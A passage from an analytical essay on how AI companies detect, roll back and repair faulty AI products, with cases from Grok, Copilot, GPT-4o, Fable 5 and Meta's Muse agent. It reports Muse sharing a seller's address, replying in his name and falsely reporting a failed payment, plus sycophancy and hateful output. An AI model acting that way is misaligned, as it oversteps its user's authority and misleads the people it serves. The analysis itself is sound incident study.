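The cause is less certain than this account suggests. According to JNS, xAI said the underlying model was not responsible. But in a post quoted by Maginative, Musk said he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, and blamed "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Both explanations may be partly right. If the old instructions encouraged Grok to mirror the posts it was answering, they would explain why the behavior began so suddenly. But a model whose training had made it less willing to write such things might have resisted those instructions. In that case, removing them would have stopped the behavior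 without fixing the weakness in the model.

xAI had already had a warning. In May 2025, Grok had repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, and xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt. It then published the prompt so that outsiders could inspect it, as Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) recalled. That was a sensible response, but in July the harmful instructions came in through another part of the code, where readers of the published prompt would probably not have seen them. The danger was an old one, too. Twitter users had led Microsoft's chatbot Tay into similar statements in 2016, less than 24 hours after its release.

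### Grok's image edits, January 2026

By early January 2026, people were using Grok's photo editing to digitally undress women and children in pictures without their consent. Researchers found that it was producing thousands of such images an hour, according to Nolan (2026).

In this case the software largely did what its users asked. The fault was offering it to a huge audience with too few limits on what it would do to pictures of real people. An earlier version of the model would not necessarily have behaved better. The company also did not need a better way to detect the problem, because victims and journalists were already complaining. PBS reported that press inquiries at first received only the reply "legacy media lies".

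On January 9, xAI limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers, reasoning that it could more easily hold them to account. But TechSpot found that the restriction blocked free users only when they made requests in public replies to Grok. Free users could still edit images on X's desktop site or by pressing and holding a picture in the X app, and nothing had changed in Grok's separate app.

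Kapoor (2026) reported in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that X announced broader measures on January 14. The Grok account would no longer edit pictures to put real people in bikinis or underwear for anyone, including subscribers. X would also block users from creating such images, but only in places where they were illegal. The same day, after the feature had already launched, Musk invited users to try to break Grok's image moderation.

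The two announcements were five days apart. If people had kept making even 1,000 abusive images an hour through the remaining routes, they would have made 120,000 more in that time. The actual number is unknown and could be much lower, since the restriction closed the most visible route and the outcry may have deterred some people.

### Copilot and confidential email, January to February 2026

Microsoft sells an AI assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, inside the office software that businesses use. A company can mark an email as confidential and set a policy that keeps Copilot from reading it. In early 2026, a bug was causing Copilot Chat to summarize some of these emails in people's drafts and sent items.

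Microsoft gradually released the Copilot Chat features to business customers from September 2025, according to CPO Magazine's *Bug in Copilot AI Tool Creates Summaries of Confidential Emails*. Either Microsoft did not catch the bug during that rollout, or a later update introduced it after the rollout had finished.

Customers first noticed the problem on January 21, 2026, according to Neowin's *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization*. Microsoft logged the issue on February 3. The Stack, a technology news site that saw the company's alerts, reported that engineers identified faulty code and began deploying a patch within three hours. Neowin said a staggered fix began on February 10. The two reports may describe different steps of the same repair.

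Whichever date is right, the fix took weeks to reach every business, even though Microsoft ran the service and finding the faulty code took hours. Counting from January 21, the problem took at least 13 days to detect and at least another 16 to fix for everyone. On February 19, Microsoft was still monitoring the fix as it spread to the last affected customers.

The harm may have been modest. Microsoft said nobody gained access to information they weren't already allowed to see, because Copilot was summarizing emails the user had written. When The Stack asked whether any data had left the customers' organizations, Microsoft did not answer directly. Either way, businesses that had relied on their confidentiality labels had good reason to be annoyed.

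### Where the faults came from

GPT-4o is the clearest example of a fault in a new model. Two other failures involved retrieval, the step in which software fetches material for the model to read. Google's software fetched a joke about rocks, and Microsoft's fetched confidential emails it should have skipped. Grok's July posts came at least partly from its instructions. Product decisions were central to the problems with Apple's headlines and Grok's image edits. The "disregard" bug appeared after a feature was expanded. The cause of the liver answers is unclear, but it may have been a combination of a model that left out important details and a decision to provide summaries for that kind of question at all.

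A company that releases only its new models in stages would therefore not address many of these faults. It would also have to stage changes to prompts, data sources and features, which happen far more often and usually without an announcement.

Companies sometimes took longer to act on a fault than to detect it. Apple had the BBC's complaint for about a month before it suspended the summaries, and xAI at first dismissed questions about its image tool. Both companies could have acted sooner with the information they had. Owning the product lets a company repair it quickly, but whether it does depends partly on whether it accepts that there is a problem.

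### The failures nobody hears about

Eight famous failures are a poor sample of all the faults in AI launches. A company that finds a fault while one percent of users have the new version can withdraw it quietly, and it rarely has a reason to publicize it. If one company's gradual launches caught 98 of 100 serious faults, and another company had only two serious faults and did not launch gradually, both would have two public failures, and an outsider could not tell which company's method worked.

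The sample also leaves out faults that nobody has noticed. Those have the longest detection lags, so the lags in these cases are probably shorter than is typical. Companies that explain their mistakes can look worse than those that don't. The public knows that OpenAI misjudged its expert testers' warnings only because OpenAI said so, and Apple or xAI may have overruled similar warnings without disclosing it.

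These cases also do not show whether built-in distribution makes failures more likely. Testing that would require a comparison with similar features that spread slowly, and GPT-4o is a poor example of one because it had an audience of half a billion.

The table gives the dates and measures for each case. "Unknown" means that the company has not made the information public.

| Case and likely origin | Audience | Prior testing | Who noticed, and detection lag | First mitigation | Full fix | What remained |
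|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews, May 2024 (retrieval) | All US users of Google Search | Volunteer trial, red teams, sample searches, share of live traffic | Users; about 6 to 12 days after launch at most | "Swift action" in the week of May 20 | Over a dozen changes by May 30, but not complete | Glue answer still appeared in June |
| Liver test answers, January 2026 (unclear) | Over 2 billion users of AI Overviews | Extra checks for health searches | The Guardian; lag unknown | Removal of summaries for two searches | Unknown | Reworded searches could still produce summaries |
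| "Disregard" bug, May 2026 (feature expansion) | Over 2.5 billion a month | Unknown | A user on X; Google acknowledged it the same day, start unknown | Unknown | By June 26 | Chatty replies to some phrases in mid-June |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 (new model) | 500 million a week | Standard tests, expert testers, A/B test | OpenAI, partly through user feedback; about 3 days | New system prompt on the night of April 27 | Rollback from April 28, about 24 hours | Older concerns about sycophancy in GPT-4o |
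| Apple news summaries, December 2024 (small model and product decision) | Owners of the latest iPhones who used the option | Unknown | BBC and other news organizations; complaint in December | Promise of clearer labels in January | Suspension announced mid-January, delivered through system updates | Summaries for other apps, in italics |
| Grok posts, July 2025 (instructions, possibly also the model) | Users of X | Unknown | Users of X; under 16 hours | Replies disabled after 16 hours | Old code removed by July 12 | Possible weakness in the underlying model |
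| Grok image edits, January 2026 (product decision) | Users of X and the Grok app | Unknown | Victims, researchers and journalists; lag unknown | Partial limit to subscribers on January 9 | Broader limits on January 14, but not complete | Some images still allowed where legal |
| Copilot and confidential email, 2026 (retrieval) | Business customers of Microsoft 365 | Gradual launch from September 2025 | Customers; at least 13 days if the bug began by January 21 | Patch from February 3 or 10 | Still reaching the last customers on February 19 | Unanswered question about whether data left organizations |

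## How quickly can a company withdraw or repair a model everywhere?

A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it from everyone within hours, and can block a single bad answer in minutes. Repairing the fault often takes much longer, because people have to find the cause, build a fix and check that it works. Owning the product does little to speed up this work.

It helps to split the response lag *R* into the time *a* that a company takes to decide on a repair, the time *b* to build and test it, and the time *d* to deliver it to all users:

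*R* = *a* + *b* + *d*.

If central control cuts delivery from 30 days to one and the repair is ready immediately, the total time falls by 97%. If the repair takes 120 days to build, the total falls by only 19%, from 150 days to 121. Any of the three parts can take up most of the time. Apple spent about a month deciding to suspend its news summaries. Microsoft found the code behind its confidential email bug within hours, then needed weeks to deliver the patch to every customer.

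### How a server-side rollback works

A company rolls back a model by sending people's requests to the previous version. It therefore has to keep that version, along with the system prompt, filters and tool settings that went with it. Nobody has tested the old model with a newer prompt. Restoring the wrong piece can also do harm, as when xAI accidentally brought back old instructions for Grok.

A program called a router receives each request and picks the servers that will answer it. During a launch, engineers set the router to send a growing share of traffic to the new model, and during a rollback they send that traffic back to the old one. Separate switches called feature flags let them turn off part of a product, such as image editing, without installing new software. If the service stores answers to common questions, engineers also have to delete the ones the faulty model wrote, or people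 will keep getting them.

The old version also needs computers to run on. After a successful launch, a company has little reason to leave expensive chips idle, so it probably gives most of them to the new model. It then has to roll back in batches. It loads the old model onto whatever capacity is spare, moves some traffic there, and reuses the chips this frees for the next batch. If the spare capacity is a share *s* of what the service needs, and each batch takes a time *t*, the whole rollback takes about

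*T* = *t* / *s*.

If each batch takes half an hour, a full rollback takes five hours with 10% spare capacity and 25 hours with 2%. These figures assume that both versions need the same computing power. An older model that needs more would take longer to restore, and a rollback at night, when fewer people use the service, would be quicker.

Engineers check each batch for errors and slow responses before moving more traffic. They should also confirm that the original fault is gone. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o because it wanted to keep the service stable, though it has not said how much spare capacity it had.

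A slow rollback does less harm than its length suggests. If traffic moves back steadily over 24 hours, the average user stays on the faulty version for 12 hours, so that version gives half as many bad answers as it would if everyone waited the full day.

### Why companies try narrow repairs first

A rollback is one of several possible repairs, which the table orders roughly from narrow to broad. The times are estimates for a company that hosts the model, has the tools ready and has already decided to act.

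| Repair | Time to take effect | What it leaves unfixed |
|---|---|---|
| Block one query | Minutes | Other wordings of the same question |
| Stop the feature on a topic | Minutes to hours | Questions that the topic detector misses, and the same fault on other topics |
| Change the system prompt | Hours | The model's underlying tendency, which can return in long or unusual conversations |
| Add an output filter | Hours to days | Bad answers that the filter misses |
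| Restore the old model | Hours to a day or more | The old model's own faults, and any fault outside the model |
| Close the feature | Minutes to hours | The cause of the fault, which will return with the feature unless someone repairs it |

Broader repairs tend to take longer, but turning off a feature is the broadest repair and technically one of the quickest. It needs no new code and no computers to run an older model. Companies tend to leave it until late because it also removes everything that worked, so most of the delay comes from deciding to do it.

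Changing the system prompt or adding a filter can have side effects that are easy to underestimate. A system prompt goes out with every request, so a sentence added to correct one answer in 100,000 may also change the other 99,999. A filter can block far more good answers than bad ones. Suppose a service gives a billion answers a day and 10,000 of them are dangerous. A filter that catches 90% of the dangerous answers and wrongly blocks one good answer in 1,000 would stop 9,000 dangerous answers and about a million good ones. That could still be worthwhile if the dangerous answers might kill people, but not if the filter were only catching wrong dates.

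Restoring the old model can also do harm. With the failure rates assumed earlier for Hydrogen and the model it replaced, restoring the old model reduces total harm only if one serious failure is more than 4,000 times as bad as an ordinary invention. This is a reasonable argument for trying a narrow repair first when the new model is better on average, but a weak one when nobody yet understands the fault, because a narrow repair requires knowing what to block.

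### A plan for withdrawing dangerous models

The most detailed public plan for such repairs predates most of the products described here. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, adapted methods that cybersecurity teams use to respond to attacks. They were mainly concerned with catastrophes, such as a model that helps someone design a dangerous virus, and they sorted a developer's options into five kinds:

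- **User-based restrictions** block particular people or groups, or limit access to an approved list.
- **Access frequency limits** cap how many prompts, users or applications a model can serve in a given time.
- **Capability or feature restrictions** filter the model's output, shorten the text it can consider at once, or limit how far it can act without a person.
- **Use case restrictions** forbid high-stakes applications or take away tools such as web browsing.
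- **Shutdown** ranges from taking the model off the market to destroying it.

Companies can combine these. xAI's subscriber-only limit on Grok's image editing was a user-based restriction, though it missed some routes into the feature.

Rollback is not one of the five kinds. The framework includes an earlier model mainly as a fallback for customers who would otherwise lose service, with a warning that the earlier model may have the same problem. This approach makes sense when two generations of a model share a dangerous ability, but it suits everyday faults less well, since a new one such as flattery may be mild or absent in the earlier version.

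The plan has four phases. In preparation, the company decides what would trigger a response, who can order one and what customers will use instead. In monitoring and analysis, it looks for trouble and separates real incidents from false alarms. In execution, it first contains the damage and then repairs the cause. In recovery and follow-up, it tests the repair before restoring service, informs customers and works out why its earlier checks missed the fault.

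Much of the preparation is meant to reduce *a*, the time to decide. O'Brien and colleagues point to the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop it, and to Amazon's customer support staff, who can withdraw a product after reports of defects. They also suggest that some responses should be automatic, because software can fail before people have time to meet. In 2012, a software glitch cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour.

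In one invented scenario, a model starts giving unrelated answers at 1 AM. An automatic limit cuts off most users once 3% of responses are unsatisfactory. By 5 AM, the security team has worked out that something has hijacked customers' requests, and the team's leader shuts the model down without waking the chief executive. A 3% limit is useful for a failure that dramatic, but it would never detect a fault in one answer per 100,000.

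### Why a company might hesitate

A developer that withdraws a model may damage its reputation by breaking its customers' products, lose revenue when those customers switch to a competitor, and face legal claims if its contracts did not allow for the withdrawal. O'Brien and colleagues note that these harms grow as people come to depend on a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days, so no one had time to come to depend on either.

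Competition adds to the problem. A cautious company may lose business to one that keeps a similarly dangerous model on sale, and openly available models may soon catch up with the one it withdrew. The framework also warns that competitive pressure could lead companies to play down risks before a launch and rely too heavily on fixing them afterwards. This is a good objection to the strong form of the speed argument. Executives who believe they can undo any mistake within a day may spend less on testing, and mistakes could increase enough to cancel the benefit of faster repairs.

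Withdrawing a model has somewhat different consequences for a company with built-in distribution. If Google turned off AI Overviews, users would still have the ordinary search results and no customer's software would break. But Google would lose whatever the feature earns and have to admit to a very large audience that something had gone wrong.

### What companies have adopted

The clearest answers come from a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. OpenAI replied that it could quickly roll back models worldwide and restrict functions such as tool use, citing the GPT-4o rollback. It also described escalation thresholds and on-call staff. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave an answer that is easier to check. It said it could restore a previous version globally within 12 hours, had successfully tested a full rollback in the past year, and had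 held at least one live emergency drill. It also reported a named incident commander and staff on duty around the clock.

These are the companies' own descriptions. Twelve hours is also long for a very large service. If the same fault affected one answer in 100,000, a service giving a billion answers a day would produce 5,000 more bad answers in that time. But a tested limit is more useful than a promise to act "rapidly", because outsiders can compare it with what happens in the next incident.

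In evidence accompanying the survey, the institute found no public framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The companies may well have had internal procedures, but the public could not judge them.

Most large developers have published a different kind of document, a frontier safety framework, describing how they will handle extreme dangers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares the frameworks of twelve companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. One common element is a set of conditions for halting deployment, which an earlier edition, METR (2025), defines as commitments to stop deploying models if a worrying capability emerges before the company has suitable protections. The commitments therefore apply to dangers such as help with weapons, and a model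 that flatters people or misreads a blood test would probably never trigger them.

Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon covers several of the 2023 framework's tools under other names, such as trusted access, a form of approved list. These tools also do little about wrong answers to honest questions.

It is also unclear who can order a halt. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that several companies had published fuller frameworks, but these sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making authority. It could not determine which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a deployment independently of executives, and it recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group.

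That criticism matters more for some repairs than others. An engineer on duty can probably block a query or reverse a bad update without asking the board. But if the repair requires closing a profitable feature used by a billion people, how long the fault lasts may depend on the executives' willingness to act.

### Fable 5 and four kinds of control

In June 2026, a model disappeared from several kinds of service on the same night, which allows a rare comparison between them. Anthropic had released the model, Claude Fable 5, on June 9. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic thought the finding too minor to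 justify a recall, but complied.

The order was in effect a broad user-based restriction. Fortune (2026) reported that it also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying, presumably because it could not reliably tell who was a foreign national. A company can apply a narrow restriction only if it can identify the users it covers.

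Anthropic received the order at 5:21 PM Eastern time. It announced the suspension on its status page about three and a half hours later, according to a copy of the notice in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). The notice covered Anthropic's own app and its API.

Amazon also offered the models through Bedrock, its service for businesses. In a notice 36 minutes after Anthropic's, Amazon said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions (Pingoru, *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia*, 2026).

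Netlify, which hosts websites, also offered Fable 5 to its customers through a gateway for AI models. More than seven hours after Anthropic's notice, Netlify told them that requests naming Fable 5 were failing, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). These times show when notices were posted, so the models may have stopped working earlier or later. Still, they suggest that withdrawal was fast everywhere and that the difficulty for customers was finding something to use instead. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) reported that on some services, sessions already running failed, while new requests switched automatically to another model.

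Bringing the model back took much longer. The government lifted its controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms the next day, 19 days after withdrawing it. Amazon had removed the model within an hour of Anthropic. But that week Amazon was still working to return the model to Bedrock, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026).

Filters added to a returning model can also block legitimate requests. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes how Fable's new guardrails sent some cybersecurity questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Within days, users complained that Fable was refusing basic biology questions and handling fewer coding tasks. Anthropic said it would try to better separate misuse from legitimate requests.

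The table compares four arrangements, including one that Fable 5 did not have, in which people download the model.

| Arrangement | Withdrawing the model | Moving everyone to a repaired or older version | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own surface | Minutes to hours | Hours to a day or more, with no action by users | Little on the servers |
| API with fixed versions | Hours, but customers' products may break | Each customer has to test the replacement and switch | Customers still on the faulty version, unless the developer withdraws it |
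| Model run by a partner | Hours, if the partner cooperates | The partner has to install the new version, which may take days | Any copy that the partner has not removed |
| Downloadable model | Impossible to enforce | Each user has to choose to download it | Every existing copy |

Letting API customers stay on a particular model version can protect them from a fault or prolong their exposure to it. If a developer's new model has a fault, a shop that stayed on the old one never gets it. But if the shop has already moved to the faulty model, returning the developer's own app to the old version doesn't help the shop's customers. The developer can withdraw the faulty version, as Anthropic did, but this breaks software that depends on it. It can also add a filter on its servers, which takes effect for every customer at once.

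When a partner runs the model, the speed of a withdrawal or repair depends on the partner's relationship with the developer. Amazon acted within hours, but it faced a government order and wide publicity. A partner might be slower to withdraw a popular model over a fault in its medical advice. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend that contracts require partners that have a copy of the model to make the developer's corrections.

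Downloadable models fall outside their framework, because the developer has no way to enforce a restriction on someone else's computer. It can publish a corrected version and delete the old download page, but existing copies remain. Recall may still be possible for large users, since most big deployments run on rented cloud computers, which the cloud provider could shut down once they were found. The permanence of copies also helps honest users, because an order sent to the developer cannot make their software stop working overnight. Models stored on phones fall in between, since they can be repaired, but the repair has to wait for an update.

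### What EchoLeak shows about central patching

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a good test of how much central control helps when a repair is hard to build. In January 2025, Aim Security reported a critical Copilot flaw that it named EchoLeak. Goldman (2025) reported in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found more problems in May. Microsoft finished the repair that month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The public learned of the flaw on June 11.

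SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft had repaired the flaw on its servers before announcing it. Central patching therefore delivered the repair as its defenders promise. Customers did not have to do anything, and none stayed exposed because someone forgot to install an update. Attackers also had no chance to use the announcement to target companies that were slow to update.

But the repair took between three and five months from Aim's report, depending on the exact dates. Aim's cofounder, Adir Gruss, called the delay unusually long and said that Microsoft had needed time to involve the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them. In the terms used above, *d* was small and *b* was very large. Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers, and the entry in GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, lists no known exploitation. If attackers had found the flaw first, owning the servers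 would not by itself have helped Microsoft produce a working repair any sooner.

### Repairs that nobody hears about

When a repair requires nothing from customers, the company also has little reason to tell them about it. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) acknowledged that cloud companies traditionally kept quiet about flaws they had fixed on their own servers. In that post, Microsoft promised to list critical flaws in its cloud services in the CVE catalogue, the standard public record of security flaws, even when customers had nothing to install.

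EchoLeak got such an entry. In May 2026, Microsoft disclosed eight more critical flaws in services it runs, all already repaired, according to Security Point Break (2026). Disclosure is an improvement because businesses that learn of a flaw afterwards can at least check whether anyone used it against them. But the promise covers only critical flaws, and outsiders have to trust the company's judgment of what is critical.

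Faults in a model's behavior have no equally established catalogue. If Google changed a prompt tonight to stop AI Overviews from giving a wrong dose, the people who had already read the wrong dose would probably never find out. Researchers would not know there had been a fault to study, and other companies could repeat it. This could happen without Google hiding anything, if it treated the change as routine, as most such changes are.

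### Does the advantage come from ownership or hosting?

A company can withdraw or repair a model quickly mostly because it hosts the model. Anthropic owns no search engine, phone operating system or messaging network, yet it withdrew Fable 5 from its own app and API within hours. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in an app it had built itself. Any developer that keeps its model on servers it controls can filter answers, change routing or shut the model down. A company that owns a popular product but lets people download its model cannot recall the downloaded copies.

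A company that runs the product can repair more than one that only hosts the model. A developer that only sells an API cannot repair a shop's search system or remove a badly designed button from the shop's website. Google can change the model, the pages it reads and the rule for when a summary appears, and most of the failures described earlier needed such repairs. Google can also choose a replacement model for everyone, whereas each API customer has to test its own. But OpenAI has the same control over ChatGPT without any built-in distribution.

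Owning a product that billions of people already used therefore adds little to the speed of repair. It mostly adds to the size of the audience, so each hour of delay does more harm. The fair comparison for Google's speed is another company that hosts its model and runs its own app, and Google has no obvious advantage over such a company in making repairs. A company that gives up a staged release because it can roll back quickly is relying on an ability that competitors with smaller audiences also have, and those competitors have less to lose if the rollback is slow.

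## What can a rollback not undo?

A rollback on a company's servers changes the answers people get from then on. It does not cancel an order that an AI agent has already placed, or undo what someone has already done on bad advice. It also does not change models stored on phones and laptops. To repair those, the company has to get a new file onto each device.

### Models stored on phones and computers

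Google's Chrome browser and Android can both run Gemini Nano, a small model that works on the device itself. Websites can use it in Chrome to summarize or proofread text, and Chrome uses it to detect scams. According to Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025), Chrome checks for a new version of the model when the browser starts, downloads it in the background while the old one keeps working, then switches without a restart. Each update is a complete copy of the model, because working out the differences between two such large files can be slow.

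A repair could therefore reach someone who opens Chrome every morning within about a day, but someone who leaves the browser open for two weeks may keep the faulty model that whole time. Chrome checks every day for new adapters, small files of extra parameters that specialize the model for one task, so Google can repair an adapter sooner than it can repair a fault in the underlying model.

It is also hard to tell who has received a repair. Thomas Steiner, answering Ellis (2025) in Chrome's developer group, wrote that users won't know when an update has happened and that Chrome deliberately hides the model's version from websites. A developer can look it up on an internal Chrome page, but only for the computer they are using. If a visitor complains about a bad summary, the website's owner can't easily find out which version of the model the visitor had.

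On Android, a background service called AICore manages Gemini Nano. According to a reply in *How to deploy AICore/Gemini Nano on Pixel/Other devices?*, a thread on Google's AI forum, new versions arrive through Google Play system updates, which Google can deliver without a new version of Android. However, Google needs a full Android update to change the list of system apps allowed to connect to AICore.

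After an update, an Android phone keeps both the old and the new model for up to three days and can return to the old one instantly if the new one runs into an error, according to Google's *About Android AICore*. This works well when a model crashes, but it probably helps much less when a model gives bad advice, because bad advice doesn't trigger an error. OpenAI took about three days to recognize that its April 2025 update had made GPT-4o too flattering. After a delay that long, an Android phone might already have deleted the old model, and Google would have to send gigabytes of data again to restore it.

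Apple ties its on-device model to the operating system. Apple warned developers in *Foundation Models updates* that the model would change when users updated to iOS 26.4, and again with iOS 27. A phone that stays on an older system keeps the older model.

Many phones stay on an older system for months. Apple released iOS 26 on September 15, 2025, and 150 days later 66% of iPhones were running it, according to 9to5Mac's *Are people updating to iOS 26?* MacRumors' *Apple Reveals How Many iPhones Were Running iOS 26 Before WWDC* (2026) put the share at 79% by June 7, 2026. The remaining iPhones were on iOS 18 (14% of the total) or something older (7%), according to iClarified's *iOS 26 Adoption Reaches 86% on Recent iPhones, 79% Overall [Chart]* (2026).

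These figures give a minimum for how long a repair would take if Apple put it in a release like iOS 26. At least 34% of iPhones lacked the update throughout the first 150 days, and at least 21% lacked it for the next 115. The average wait was therefore at least

0.34 × 150 + 0.21 × 115 ≈ 75 days.

By comparison, the average wait in OpenAI's 24-hour GPT-4o rollback was probably about half a day.

The 75-day figure includes phones too old for Apple's AI features. For iPhones introduced in the last four years, the same calculation gives about 55 days. Apple counts only devices that used the App Store on the day it measured, which may leave out the phones people use least. A small, urgent update might spread faster than a yearly release that changes how the whole phone looks, but Apple's figures don't show how fast.

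New versions of Android spread far more slowly. Google released Android 16 in June 2025. heise online's *New numbers on version distribution* put its share at 7.5%, and Android Authority's *Android 16 is off to a strong start* (2026) dates that figure to early December. If Google had tied Gemini Nano to the operating system, as Apple does with its model, a repair would have reached only a small minority of phones in six months. Google updates the model separately, so a phone with a two-year-old version of Android may get a repaired model sooner than an iPhone whose owner keeps postponing the next update. This is likely but not confirmed, because Google does not publish how quickly phones install new versions of Gemini Nano.

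Phones with older versions of Android are also partly protected, because AICore requires Android 14 or later. Android 14 and later versions add up to 44% of devices in the version table published by NoypiGeeks, so the other 56% can't receive a faulty model through AICore.

Replacing an on-device model can also break other companies' software. Apple has let outside developers train adapters for its model, but Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* states that each adapter needs a matching version of the model. An app without a compatible adapter produces an error, according to Apple documentation quoted by Crosley. Apple has released the last version of its toolkit for training adapters, which does not work with iOS 27 or later. If a replacement model on those systems made an adapter incompatible, its developer could not use the toolkit to train a new one, and people could lose a feature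 that had worked before.

### Actions an agent has already taken

An agent's mistakes can have effects outside the conversation. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots. Each has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to thousands of apps (Reynar, 2026, *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*). They can schedule meetings, make travel arrangements and debug computer systems (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*). If OpenAI found a fault in the model behind them, it could switch every agent to an earlier model, perhaps within a day. But meetings the agents had scheduled by mistake would still be in people's calendars, and an invoice sent for the wrong amount would still be in a customer's inbox.

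A rollback could undo little of what Meta's agent, Muse, did in September 2026, when Matt Robb, a YouTuber, let it handle his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day. He later said that it had accepted a low price for a keyboard and given the buyer his home address. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* that the buyer arrived at about 9:15 PM and waited. At 9:27, Muse told him "Yep I'm here!" in Robb's name, although Robb wasn't available. The buyer left eleven minutes later and gave Robb a negative rating.

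It is unclear whether Muse disobeyed anyone. David Singleton, who works on Muse, said that in similar reports Meta had investigated, the agent had consistently followed direct instructions and correctly asked for permission. Robb replied that Muse asked him about the sale only after the buyer had turned up. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, reasonably concluded that Robb's screenshots could not settle the matter. Whatever the cause, Meta could presumably delete the rating or the messages, since it owns Marketplace, but a stranger would still know where Robb lives.

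A company that owns the product where an agent acts can clean up inside that product, but once the agent has emailed an outsider or bought something from another business, the repair depends on other people. *Meta's Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414*, by The Information's reporter Brown, describes a hotel booking that went wrong. According to Le Fil IA's machine-written French summary, *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), Muse reported that a payment had failed when it had gone through, and made two bookings for the same stay. The hotel's staff cancelled one of them.

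### Asking before acting

Companies can't reliably reverse an agent's actions, so they mostly try to prevent bad ones by asking the user first. Meta said in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that Muse checks with people before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. A separate system called Sentinel controls the agent's access to the internet. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) explained that Sentinel can allow an action, block it or send it to the user for approval. Muse does low-risk tasks without asking, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*.

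OpenAI is stricter about purchases. In ChatGPT Wallet, launched on November 13, people review the items, the total and the card before every purchase and approve it with a check such as Face ID, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*. When Dots look for ways to help in the background, they use tools that can read data but not change it. OpenAI's workplace agents also need human approval by default before they change anything, though the person who sets up an agent can change this default, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*. Work, an agent from the French developer Mistral, also stops and asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system, according to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*.

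None of these companies promises a general way to undo what an agent does. Purchases come closest to being reversible, because the payment industry had ways to reverse them long before agents existed. Wallet users keep their card's protections for eligible disputes, such as a defective item, while the merchant handles returns. Muse's payments run through Link, a service from the payment company Stripe that includes purchase protections. These protections may not help if an agent buys a keyboard the person never wanted, the keyboard arrives as ordered, and the shop doesn't accept returns.

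A well-known weakness of confirmation steps is that people stop reading them. Techlicious cites a finding by Anthropic that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably fine, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But if people refused bad requests ten times as often as requests in general, they would still approve 30% of the bad ones. Confirmation also works only if the agent describes the situation correctly. If it wrongly reports that a payment failed, the user has every reason to approve a second attempt.

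The protection may also get weaker. OpenAI expects people to eventually let their agents handle purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. A spending limit caps each user's loss even when nobody is paying attention, but the total across a large audience can still be high. If a fault made one agent in 1,000 spend $50 on something useless, ten million agents would waste $500,000 even if none of them exceeded its limit.

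The company could also make the agent hold each action for a time *h* before carrying it out, then cancel everything still in the queue when it discovered a fault. If faulty requests arrived at a steady rate and the fault took a time *D* to detect, this would prevent a share *h* / *D* of the faulty actions. With detection taking three days, a one-hour delay would prevent only 1.4% of them, and a one-day delay would prevent a third. Few people would accept a one-day delay for a message to a friend, but it would matter very little for deleting old files or renewing a subscription.

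OpenAI has limited the possible damage more simply, by first offering Wallet only to US adults on its Pro plan with eligible cards. It said it wanted to learn from real-world use. A staged release suits this kind of product, because when a company can withdraw a feature but not its effects, the number of people who have it before the first serious fault matters more than how quickly the company fixes it.

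### Answers people already believe

Bad information is harder to trace than a bad purchase. OpenAI keeps a record of each purchase that a Wallet user approves, so it could probably find the people affected by a fault. But someone who reads a wrong dose above Google's search results may not be signed in, may never return to the page, and may pass the number on to a relative.

A rollback does not inform people who have already read a dangerous answer that it was wrong. The company has to identify those people, get them to open a correction, and persuade them, and it will lose some of them at each step. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 people read the answer. If the company can identify 60% of them, half of those open the correction, and half of those change their minds, it has corrected 1,500 people, or 15%.

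The last step is also uncertain for psychological reasons. In experiments, people often keep relying on a false claim after reading and accepting a correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Corrections help, but they seldom remove the claim's whole effect. Some also come too late, for example when a person has already skipped a doctor's appointment because a summary made a worrying test result look normal.

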